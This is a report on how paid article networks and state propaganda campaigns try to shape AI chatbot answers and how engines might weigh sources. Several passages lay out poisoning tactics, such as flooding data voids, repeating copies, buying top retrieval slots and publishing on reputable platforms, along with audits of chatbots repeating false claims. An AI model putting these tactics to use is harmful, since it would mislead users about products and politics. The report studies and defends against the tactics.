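In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants for recommendations in nine categories where the network was active, usually asking each question three times. The answers cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. How many of these came from the network depends on which pages are counted as belonging to it.

The strict level counts only pages written by a known network account, which made up 4.5% of the pages. The extended level adds pages elsewhere whose title closely matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account. This includes articles that other sites have copied and brings the share to 7.2%. The broad level also counts every page that names a client, which brings the share to 20%. If the herbicide maker were a client, this would include a newspaper's honest review of its spray,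 so the 20% is a ceiling on the network's share.

About 60 of the roughly 70 strict matches came from Baidu's assistant, Wenxin. These made up 18% of the pages Wenxin cited, and the network supplied them largely through Baidu's own platform. For the other eight assistants together, the strict share was only about 1% and the extended share about 3%. Tang and colleagues conclude that every assistant they tested cites the network's articles. For ChatGPT, this conclusion depends entirely on broad matches, because it cited no pages that matched at the strict or extended level.

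The figures could also be too low or too high. Some network pages probably went uncounted, because the search had found only an estimated two thirds of the reachable Bilibili accounts and the extended level would miss copies under new titles. But the questions covered the categories that the network targets, and the researchers modeled the wording on the network's own titles, so the shares would surely be lower for a random sample of what people ask. The tests of ChatGPT and Gemini used developer interfaces, with GPT-4o models from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and may not represent what users of the current products see.

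### Does paying for more articles help?

Clients presumably care more about being named in the answer than about citations. For a second set of questions, Tang and colleagues chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and compared each with a leading non-client brand in the same category. Eight assistants produced 334 usable answers, naming the client in 52% and the category leader in 68%.

Being named three quarters as often as the market leader would be an excellent result for a little-known brand, but nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these brands without the campaigns. Some of them had independent coverage, and a few may simply make good products. The gap between 52% and 68% isn't statistically significant after allowing for there being only 14 questions.

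Results also varied widely around the averages. The assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, but in at most 17% in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. The number of placements a client had published in the previous year didn't explain the difference. Across the 14 clients, its correlation with how often the client was named was slightly negative and not significant. Tang and colleagues then divided 40 more clients into four groups by placement volume and asked three assistants one question about each client. Clients in the four groups were named in 11 of 30, 11 of 29, 5 of 30 and 13 of 30 answers, which shows no trend.

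So the volume of articles doesn't predict whether an engine names a client. Articles may still have an effect, because every brand in the comparison had some, and the first few may matter more than the next five hundred. Struggling brands may also buy the most articles, which would hide a real benefit. Separating these possibilities would require assigning campaigns at random, which no one has done with real brands.

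The result conflicts less with the Fudan experiment than it seems to, because Liu and colleagues tested subjects that nobody else had written about. They found that more articles brought more citations, with diminishing returns. In an established category, extra articles compete with other brands' pages and with one another to be among the few pages the engine passes to its model. This competition may also explain why repetition looks more powerful in laboratory tests, where the model receives every copy.

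In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page named it, and 15% of the time when none did. The name may have come from the cited page, or the brand may be prominent enough to appear in both the page and the answer.

### Accurate citations of planted pages

Publicity didn't always keep bad news about a brand out of the answers. One client, a stock-advisory company, had a regulatory penalty on record. When asked whether the company was reliable, the assistants mentioned the penalty in 19 of 25 answers, although some also cited network articles defending the company. The network did better where there was less of a public record to contradict it. When asked which GEO vendors were good, the assistants named at least one vendor that the network advertised in 21 of 25 answers. Anyone who took that advice might have hired the people who wrote it, though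 those vendors may be well known for other reasons.

Checking the citations wouldn't have exposed this, because an auditor usually asks whether the cited page supports the sentence beside it, and a planted page can do that. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road bikes, it described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two of three runs, with the network's client as king. Its sources did describe that hierarchy, and on Bilibili alone, 107 accounts had put the phrase in their titles.

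One of the pages Wenxin cited came from a network account. Another was on a car website outside the network the researchers had mapped. The two pages shared a passage of 2,630 characters, so the second can't be treated as independent confirmation, though a reader might have taken it that way. The researchers couldn't tell whether one page had copied the other or both had copied something else. Gemini also repeated the hierarchy, from a network article on Bilibili. Google's AI Overviews ranked an established rival first and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

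## State campaigns and the dispute over data voids

Planted articles did best on subjects nobody else had written about, such as an invented protocol for spacecraft fuel tanks. Researchers call a question on which few reliable pages exist a data void. So when a chatbot repeats a government's false claim, the government may have manipulated it, or few other pages on the subject may have been available. Chatbots should give the government's pages less weight if the cause is manipulation, but someone needs to write better pages if the cause is a data void.

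### A network that may write for machines

Most of the dispute concerns Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a network of about 150 websites based in Moscow. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* explains that the network produces little original content and instead republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers on sites that look independent of one another. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

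In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the Pravda network's main target was probably AI systems rather than human readers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that this tactic became known as "LLM grooming". The evidence of intent is suggestive, but it doesn't show what the network's own operators intended. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes leaked documents with a similar aim.

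The network's pages are also entering the archives that developers use for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The archive held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny number compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from the pages, because most of them didn't exist before the training cutoff of the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1.

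That model did complete a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so being archived doesn't guarantee influence on a model. Common Crawl didn't capture the text of some Chinese propaganda sites at all, because its crawler doesn't run the script that loads it. If a false claim does get into a model, it is hard to remove, whereas an engine can block a website from its searches.

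### A third of answers, or a twentieth

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*. It tested each chatbot on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, using three wordings per claim, for a total of 450 answers. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2%, and were inconclusive in the rest.

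Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. That April they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited Pravda. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 false answers came from somewhere else, or from a source the chatbot didn't show.

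The citations depended heavily on the prompt:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five matching very specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they can't find anything better. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all types of prompt. They call the study preliminary, and it is small, because its 416 responses came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers.

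They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting claims as repeated when chatbots had flagged them as disinformation. The last criticism seems inconsistent with the published breakdown, which has a separate category for answers that identified disinformation, though NewsGuard may have misclassified some answers.

Leading questions can raise the rate too. Someone who asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery assumes that it did, and a chatbot trained to be helpful may supply a reason. It's fair to test such questions because people do ask them, especially after seeing a rumour, but the result applies to people who already half believe the claim.

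The effect of obscure questions can be larger still. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 70% of its answers to questions that fall in a data void, and in 1% of its other answers. If 2% of users' questions fall in a void, the overall rate is:

0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.4%

For the same chatbot, an audit would report 35.5% if half its questions came from data voids and 70% if all of them did. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of users' questions fall in voids, so Alyukov and colleagues want the companies to release aggregated data on what people ask.

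### What newer audits measure

Miller, Perry and Devine studied a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, in *GEO for Geopolitics*, a July 2026 report for the British think tank Demos. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded it, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. According to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, the researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and put them to five models in English, German and French. One claim was that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products.

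Of the models' answers, 16.6% endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, 52% rejected or debunked them, and another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. This last group shouldn't be added to the first, because an answer can omit the sanctions without repeating the claim. OpenAI objected that the study had used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral objected that its raw model lacked the safeguards of its finished product.

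Miller (2026) also argues in *AI Manipulation* that the operation set out to reach AI systems, and reports that 98% of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* replies that a common WordPress plugin applies this setting by default, and that the setting also appears on Demos's own release page. If so, the setting is not evidence of intent. Miller's more telling finding is that the models cited the operation's content through 437 different links, on a group of sites that made one source look like many.

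The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard got more reassuring results in an experiment for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR also checked ordinary search results. The chatbots left a false narrative unchallenged less often than the first page of results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often. NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every narrative, so these were probably not the emptiest data voids.

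For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index looked for such voids. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of its 128 answers.

Even that figure needs care. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found only Russian state media reporting it and no independent confirmation. The audit counts this as repeating the claim, but it's hard to think of a much better answer from those sources. Counting only answers that presented a claim as true gives lower rates:

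Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 = 34%

Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 = 20%

Those are still high. Mistral was also inconsistent. In eight attempts at the Volnoye question, its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

The audits differ too much for their rates to show whether chatbots are improving:

| Audit | Source of the questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
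| NewsGuard, 2025 | False claims spread by Pravda | 450 | 33.5% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | A mix of debunked and obscure claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, 2026 | Articles from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | 16.6% endorsed the claim or treated it as legitimate |
| NPR, 2026 | False narratives with existing fact-checks | 180 from chatbots | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly |
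| Global Disinformation Index, 2026 | Known data voids | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a caveat |

### How governments make data voids

"Grooming" describes a publisher's intent and "data void" describes the conditions in which an engine goes wrong, so both terms can apply to the same answer. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi, writing in Lawfare, accepts that some failures are accidental effects of data voids but argues that others result from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Riddle likewise considers the two sets of findings compatible.

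Inventing an event also tends to create a void. Newspapers don't report that Russia failed to capture a particular village on a particular Sunday, so the first pages about the capture come from whoever made it up. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is a reasonable inference about its strategy, but publishing costs so little that the network can fill voids without looking for them.

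Breaking news creates data voids that last only hours or days. In October 2026, a video falsely accused a US Senate candidate in Texas of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview were repeating the accusation the next morning, before an authoritative rebuttal was available. It's unclear whether the group targeted chatbots or just benefited from them.

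A government can also create a data void by silencing other people. NPR describes a study in *Nature* that found models spoke more favourably of China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. It found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Censorship can therefore sway answers without any fake websites, and searching for planted pages would not reveal it.

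### A campaign on the public record

Russia's networks hide their origins, but Israel has paid for work under contracts made public by the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do certain political or publicity work for foreign governments to register and file their materials. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on September 18, 2025. Its $6 million contract ran through the advertising group Havas.

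Most of the work targeted young people on social media, but the contract also promised websites and content to deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". In *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using front websites to influence chatbots, and defended the transparency of his work. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026) puts the contract's later value at $46.5 million, though that sum covers much more than AI.

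A second project came to light in August 2026. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looked like an American think tank, but 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the advertising firm Piro ran it with Israeli money. It published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words in nine days, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) notes that none of the reports had a byline. The only disclosure was a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page.

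Many of the titles were questions someone might ask a chatbot. One report filed with the US government, Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026), opens by saying that no court has entered a verdict. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't answer the question, because the lack of a verdict doesn't establish what happened.

It isn't clear that any of this worked. YAC News says that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have cited the material, but a citation doesn't show that the answer adopted the material's argument. *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* (Wullman, 2026) reports that Israeli officials concede they have spent millions with unimpressive results so far.

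Registration helps journalists identify the client, read the contract and find the filed texts in one place. An engine could check a website against the filings and show users who paid for it. Without that step, registration mostly informs people who read the register. A user who asks a chatbot about Gaza won't see the filing, and the disclaimer at the bottom of the page may never reach the model. If the text enters training data, even the link may disappear, a worry that Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* raises about the Hanover Institute.

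Registration also does not make a front website independent or its contents accurate. If Pravda put "funded by the Russian state" on every page, its false reports would be easier to distrust, but they would still be false.

### Removing pages and filling gaps

Engines can respond to manipulation by discounting or excluding the pages responsible. Global Disinformation Index tried this by blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites turned up for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), and the sample was too small to show a difference. Other sites may have carried the same claims. Blocking also doesn't provide the model with better sources.

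Better sources seem to help. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whose work NPR cites, found that AI tools are wrong more often where questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce. He and others found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. But a fact-check can only follow the claim it checks, so in the first hours after a claim appears, an engine should tell users how limited its sources are, as Claude did about Volnoye. This works whether the data void is accidental or deliberate.

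Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with reputable news organisations to fill voids in advance. This would be a coordinated effort to influence AI answers by a method like the Hanover Institute's, which is to predict what people will ask and publish pages that answer it. It is defensible if the pages are accurate, state who paid for them, and don't present one organisation's work as the findings of many. Filling voids would also be defensible for a government that meets the same conditions.

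State funding alone is a poor reason to reject a source. FDD, an American think tank with hawkish views on foreign policy, warns in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that chatbots often cite state-aligned media because these outlets publish a lot and are easy to access. The study began when Qatar-based Al Jazeera dominated the citations for a question about Ukraine. Al Jazeera may well have a slant, but unlike a front website funded by Russia or Israel, it publishes under its own name.

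Suppose Ukraine's government funded 500 signed pages about villages near the front. An engine could use them, but it should attribute them to Ukraine's government and count them as one source, just as it should with 500 pages that repeat Russia's defence ministry. If the Ukrainian pages proved right more often, the engine should give them more weight for that reason, and reduce it if their record got worse.

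## How sources can be weighed by credibility and independence

Credibility weighting gives more influence on an answer to sources that seem more reliable. To weight a source by its record, an engine needs a way to assess that record. Nobody can inspect every website, so researchers have tried to extend a few human judgements to the whole web, or to infer websites' reliability from the claims they make.

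### Trust that spreads from vetted sites

TrustRank, the method Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. People inspect a small set of "seed" pages, and trust then flows along links from the good seeds. The formula is almost the same as PageRank's. In PageRank, the imaginary reader sometimes jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. In TrustRank, the reader can only jump to a good seed:

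trust(p) = (1 − c) × d(p) + c × (sum, over every page q that links to p, of trust(q) ÷ number of links on q)

Here d(p) is the chance that a jump lands on page p, which is zero for every page that isn't a good seed.

Suppose a university is the only seed. It links only to a gardening club, which links only to a blog. With c = 0.85, the university scores 0.15, the club 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, and the blog 0.85 × 0.1275 = 0.108. Trust falls by 15% at each step, and a page with several links divides the trust it passes on among them. The herbicide maker's link farm raised its product page to 310 times the score of an unlinked page under PageRank, but under TrustRank the whole farm scores zero as long as no trusted page links to it, directly or through other pages.

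This changes if the club carelessly makes its one link to the farm's product page instead of the blog. The product page then receives the same 0.108, circulates it among its helpers, and ends up with 0.108 ÷ (1 − 0.85²) = 0.39, more than twice the university's score. A real club would link to many pages, so each would receive less trust, but the farm would still multiply its share by 3.6.

Gyöngyi and his co-authors tried the method on 31 million sites indexed by the search engine AltaVista. Gyöngyi inspected 1,250 candidate seeds and kept 178, all run by an identifiable institution or company. In the sample described earlier, virtually none of the sites in TrustRank's top five bands were spam, compared with almost 20% in PageRank's second-highest band. Gyöngyi also judged which sampled sites were spam, so the result depends heavily on one person's opinion.

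### Accuracy estimated from the claims

A link to a site is a recommendation, which is only indirect evidence that the site is accurate. A branch of database research called truth discovery estimates sources' accuracy from the claims they make. This is circular, because judging the sources requires knowing which claims are true, and judging the claims requires knowing which sources are accurate. The usual solution is to start with a guess, such as that every source is 80% accurate, and use it to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The software then rates each source by the average probability of its claims and repeats the process with the new ratings.

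*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives a formula for the middle step. A source with accuracy A has the weight n × A ÷ (1 − A), where n is the number of possible wrong answers. The software multiplies the weights of all the sources that support each answer, then compares the products.

Suppose the question is how many hours a dog should stay off a sprayed lawn, and there are ten possible wrong answers. A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 90, and one that is right 40% of the time has a weight of 6.7. If the good source gives 24 hours and two poor ones give 2 hours, the products are 90 and 44. Each of the nine answers that nobody gave counts as 1, so the probability of 24 hours is:

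90 ÷ (90 + 44 + 9) = 63%

A third poor source would raise the second product to 296 and reverse the result. That is reasonable if the three sources are independent, but the herbicide maker can supply a third page at any time.

Dong and her co-authors illustrate the danger with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Only source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 are copied from source 3, and source 5 adds a mistake.

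| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

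A majority vote gives the wrong answer for three of the five scientists. Repeating the calculation makes the result worse if the software ignores copying. Sources 3 and 4 agree with the majority most often, so they get the best ratings, and their shared errors then look even better supported. An earlier method called TruthFinder, which gives votes less weight in case some sources are copies, still accepted everything in source 3. A coordinated campaign could exploit the same feedback loop by publishing enough pages that agree with one another.

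Dong later worked at Google, where she and colleagues published *Knowledge-Based Trust* in 2015. Their software extracted simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from web pages and rated each page by how many of its facts were probably right. Because extraction errors can make an accurate page look wrong, the model estimated separately whether the page contained the claim and whether the claim was true. The team used 2.8 billion extracted facts to rate 119 million pages. The ratings correlated only weakly with PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

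This was a research project, not an account of how Google ranks pages, and its method only worked for facts that fit a standard form. A publisher could also build up a good rating with little effort. The herbicide maker could publish the correct Latin names of 5,000 weeds, and its claim that the spray is harmless to bees would then come from a highly rated source.

### Why shared mistakes reveal copying

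False reports spread from source to source. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines. Its method for detecting such copying relies on a question usually having one right answer but many wrong ones. Two careful sites will often agree because both are right, but they will seldom make the same mistake unless one copied the other or both copied a third.

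Suppose two lawn-care sites each answer 80% of questions correctly, each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other site. The paper's formulas then give these probabilities for a single question:

| The two sites give | If they are independent | If one copies the other | Odds of copying change by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
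| The same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is therefore as strong evidence of copying as about twenty shared right answers. If the probability of copying starts at 10%, ten shared right answers raise it to only 41%. If one of the ten shared answers is wrong, it rises to 96%.

Liu and colleagues used invented figures to trace their planted articles, much as mapmakers have long added invented streets to catch copiers.

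In the example of the five scientists, the software first put the probability that sources 1 and 2 were connected at 87%, because it had not yet determined which of their shared answers were true. After a round of voting, that probability fell to 18%, while for sources 3, 4 and 5 it stayed at 97% or more. Discounting the copies corrected two of the three errors. Taking accuracy into account as well corrected the third, and over eleven rounds the software's estimate of source 1's accuracy rose from 52% to 97%.

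A source suspected of copying still counts as part of a vote, since it may have checked some answers or added its own. Suppose three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance of being connected, and a copier takes 80% of its answers. The first source counts as one vote and the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 of a vote. The third is discounted for both earlier sources, so it counts as 0.68², or about 0.46, which brings the total to 2.14 votes.

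This method compares claims rather than wording, so it might catch articles that software looking for similar text misses because a language model has rewritten them. The "one king and four queens" hierarchy of road bikes, for example, would be suspicious however it was worded. Tang and colleagues similarly advise treating a cluster of connected accounts as dependent evidence.

But the method needs many comparable answers from each source, which most web pages don't provide. It can also mistake a fact that several honest sites failed to update for a copied error. And a campaign that copies only true statements across its sites, then adds one different lie to each, would leave few shared mistakes to find.

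### How language models weigh sources

Most answer engines leave at least some of the weighing of sources to a language model. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gave models of the time real web pages that disagreed about contentious questions. The models mostly followed the page that seemed most relevant to the question and largely ignored features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. A herbicide maker would therefore have had an advantage with these models if it had put the gardener's exact question in its page's heading.

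That study examined what the pages contained, not who published them. Schuster tested the effect of the publisher by showing models two tables that differed in one fact about an invented person, place or product. The models favoured governments and newspapers until the weaker source's claim appeared twice. Further tests suggest that they were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it. Two copies from different social media users shifted the models' answer probabilities by 34 points on average. Two copies from the same user shifted them by 30, even though only a second user could add evidence. Naming both users above a single copy shifted them by only 6.

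All 13 models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, even though account holders can often buy followers. Asking a model which sources it trusts isn't a reliable check for these preferences, because in 38 of 195 comparisons the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it acted on.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Retraining worked better. In a small Google model, it reduced the effect of repetition by 78% when a government agency contradicted a social media user.

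A model may also recognise a bad claim and use it anyway. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that on logic puzzles, models adopted wrong answers from outside 93% to 100% of the time, even though they had correctly rejected the same answers when asked to check them. An engine that has a model vet each page may therefore need separate software to remove the pages that fail.

No single instruction about copies suits every model and case. Shao and colleagues told Claude Haiku 5.5 to count each source once. Its estimates improved when the reports from a source were exact copies and got worse when the reports' errors were independent. GPT-6 Luna followed the same instruction closely in only 165 of 744 cases. Its estimates still improved, even with independent errors, because they had been so far off before the instruction.

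Live engines do seem more likely to mention a brand when more sources name it. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 614 questions to the web and app versions of four Chinese assistants. Only 8.3% of the brands in the cited pages appeared in the answers. The number of cited sources naming a brand was the best predictor of whether it appeared, ahead of a site-quality score based on traditional search ratings. The researchers, who work for a Beijing technology company, didn't test whether those sources were independent, and good brands may simply attract more mentions. Tang and colleagues found no such link with the number of paid articles a client had published, perhaps because most were never cited.

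### How credible are the pages that engines cite?

Recent audits give a moderately favourable picture of Google. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) scored the websites cited in 7,583 overviews collected in March and April 2026, using a 0-to-1 index that combines expert and public ratings. The cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for sites on the first page of ordinary results. Platforms with little editorial control, such as Facebook and Reddit, supplied 14% of the overviews' links and 50% of those in ordinary results.

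The overviews' advantage depends on which ordinary results one counts. The top result averaged 0.78, while the overviews for the same searches averaged 0.74, so someone who read only the first result would see a slightly more credible source on average. The index also left out 40% of the overviews' links and about half of the ordinary ones, and another index showed no significant difference between the two groups. The credibility of the cited sites also had little to do with whether their pages supported the overviews' claims.

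*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also found that AI agents prefer more "authoritative" websites, but it measured authority with Tranco, which ranks websites by popularity rather than accuracy.

Reputation is hardest to use for the many obscure sites that engines cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 25 most-cited websites supplied 24% of the citations, and a third of those went to government sites. But 59% of the cited websites received only one citation. An engine's staff could vet 25 websites in a week, but not the thousands of others.

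A detection program classified about 16% of the cited pages it could read as AI-generated. The rate ranged from 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot, and 97% of these pages were outside the top 25 websites. The true share may be higher, because the program missed nearly a third of the articles in a test on sites known for AI-written text. An AI-generated page may be accurate, but it takes little effort to produce, so its existence is weak evidence that anyone checked it.

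AI systems from the same company can cite very different mixes of sources. In an audit of mental health questions, *Sources of Truth* (2026) found that government and public bodies supplied 26% of ChatGPT's English citations but 71% of those from GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that the auditors accessed through the developer interface. The small model cited no commercial health sites. An AI system could apparently cite institutions much more than ChatGPT does, though the audit doesn't show which mix gives better answers.

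Users can't easily tell from an answer whether its sources are good. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that web-based answers with sources that reviewers had flagged were no worse than others in fluency, topicality or scope. Only the reviewers' overall judgement of whether an answer was fit to publish partly reflected the problem.

### Limiting what a few pages can do

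Another approach is to limit the damage from bad pages that get through. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer the question from each retrieved page separately, so that a malicious page can't affect the answers drawn from the others. Software then combines the answers. In one version, it counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards the rare keywords, and has the model write a final answer from the rest.

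For certain questions, RobustRAG's answer will provably stay accurate if no more than a set number of the retrieved pages are malicious. This guarantee is more complicated than that of a simple majority vote but has the same form. Suppose an engine gets a separate answer from each of ten retrieved pages, and eight of the answers are that a spray harms bees. An attacker who replaces one of those eight pages changes the vote from 8–2 to 7–3. A second replacement makes it 6–4, and a third makes it a tie. The correct answer therefore survives any two replacements, whatever the new pages contain, even hidden instructions to the model.

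The proof doesn't show that the number will stay below that limit. The guarantee restricts the influence of a few pages, but a single company can own many. If the herbicide maker's articles fill six of the ten places, they have a 6–4 majority, and the software discards the honest pages as outliers. In a data void, the maker's articles might fill all ten.

ReliabilityRAG, a 2025 design, uses signals of each page's likely reliability, such as its search ranking. It also has the model answer from each page separately, then looks for the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, favouring higher-ranked pages. This helps if attackers struggle to reach the top of the rankings. But six paid articles that agree with one another can still form the largest group, and one article on a site that engines favour may rank well from the start.

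Copy detection could fix this by giving each probable origin one vote. The maker's six articles would then count once, and the maker would lose 4–1. But if the four honest pages all rely on the same university trial, they would also count once, making it a tie. A tie may correctly reflect the number of independent sources, but the engine would still have to judge whether the university or the maker is more credible.

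Voting also works against correct information that is new. If a manufacturer recalls a spray this morning, one page reports the recall and nine older pages still recommend the product. A design that prevents one malicious page from changing the answer will usually prevent the recall page from changing it too.

### Newcomers, small languages and unread pages

Credibility weighting has similar drawbacks for publishers. In the AltaVista data, more than a third of the sites had no links from other sites, so they would get no trust unless someone chose them as seeds. PageRank had also put them at the bottom. Gyöngyi couldn't classify 43 of the 1,000 sites he sampled, mostly East Asian ones, because they had no English translation. People who choose seeds will tend to choose sites they can read, and an excellent lawn guide in a language with few websites will have few trusted sites to link to it.

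Lists of approved sites can be stricter. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a list of 1,397 websites for checking claims in Japanese, made for a benchmark, where consistency matters more than coverage. The list draws on the websites of 1,029 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and leaves out blogs because it is often unclear who is responsible for them. Such rules can favour companies over independent experts, since they could admit a publicly traded herbicide maker's website but not a botanist's personal blog.

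Weighting sources by fame would tend to widen the advantage that established names already have. Zhen et al. cite a study by Kumar in which global household brands appeared in 73% of relevant AI answers and small brands in 11%. Some of that gap is probably deserved, and the study doesn't show how much of it comes from credibility weighting.

An engine could help newcomers by treating an unknown site as uncertain instead of untrusted. Gyöngyi's paper uses a simple version of this as a baseline, giving every uninspected page a score of one half. But a company with a bad record could then abandon its old site and open fifty new ones, each starting at one half. If new sites start at zero instead, the botanist may never find readers. The fairest compromise is probably to let an unknown site influence an answer when its claims are easy to check, and to require a track record when readers would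 have to take its word.

People will also disagree about the ratings. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news answers, labels Al Jazeera as state-controlled, along with Russia's RT and China's Xinhua, but not the BBC or Germany's Deutsche Welle, which it classes as editorially independent. There are arguments for that distinction, but many of Al Jazeera's readers would reject it, and building it into an engine would mean taking a side for them.

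A website's rating is also a poor guide to its pages when anyone can publish there. The index used in the audit of AI Overviews rates Facebook 0.41 overall and its news section 0.83, but it doesn't rate a botanist's post separately from a spammer's. Gyöngyi's team had the same problem in 2003 with 22 sites that hosted personal pages, and left them out because they were neither good nor bad as a whole. A campaign can exploit this by placing a paid article on a platform that reviews submissions in minutes, where the article benefits from the reputation earned by the best contributors.

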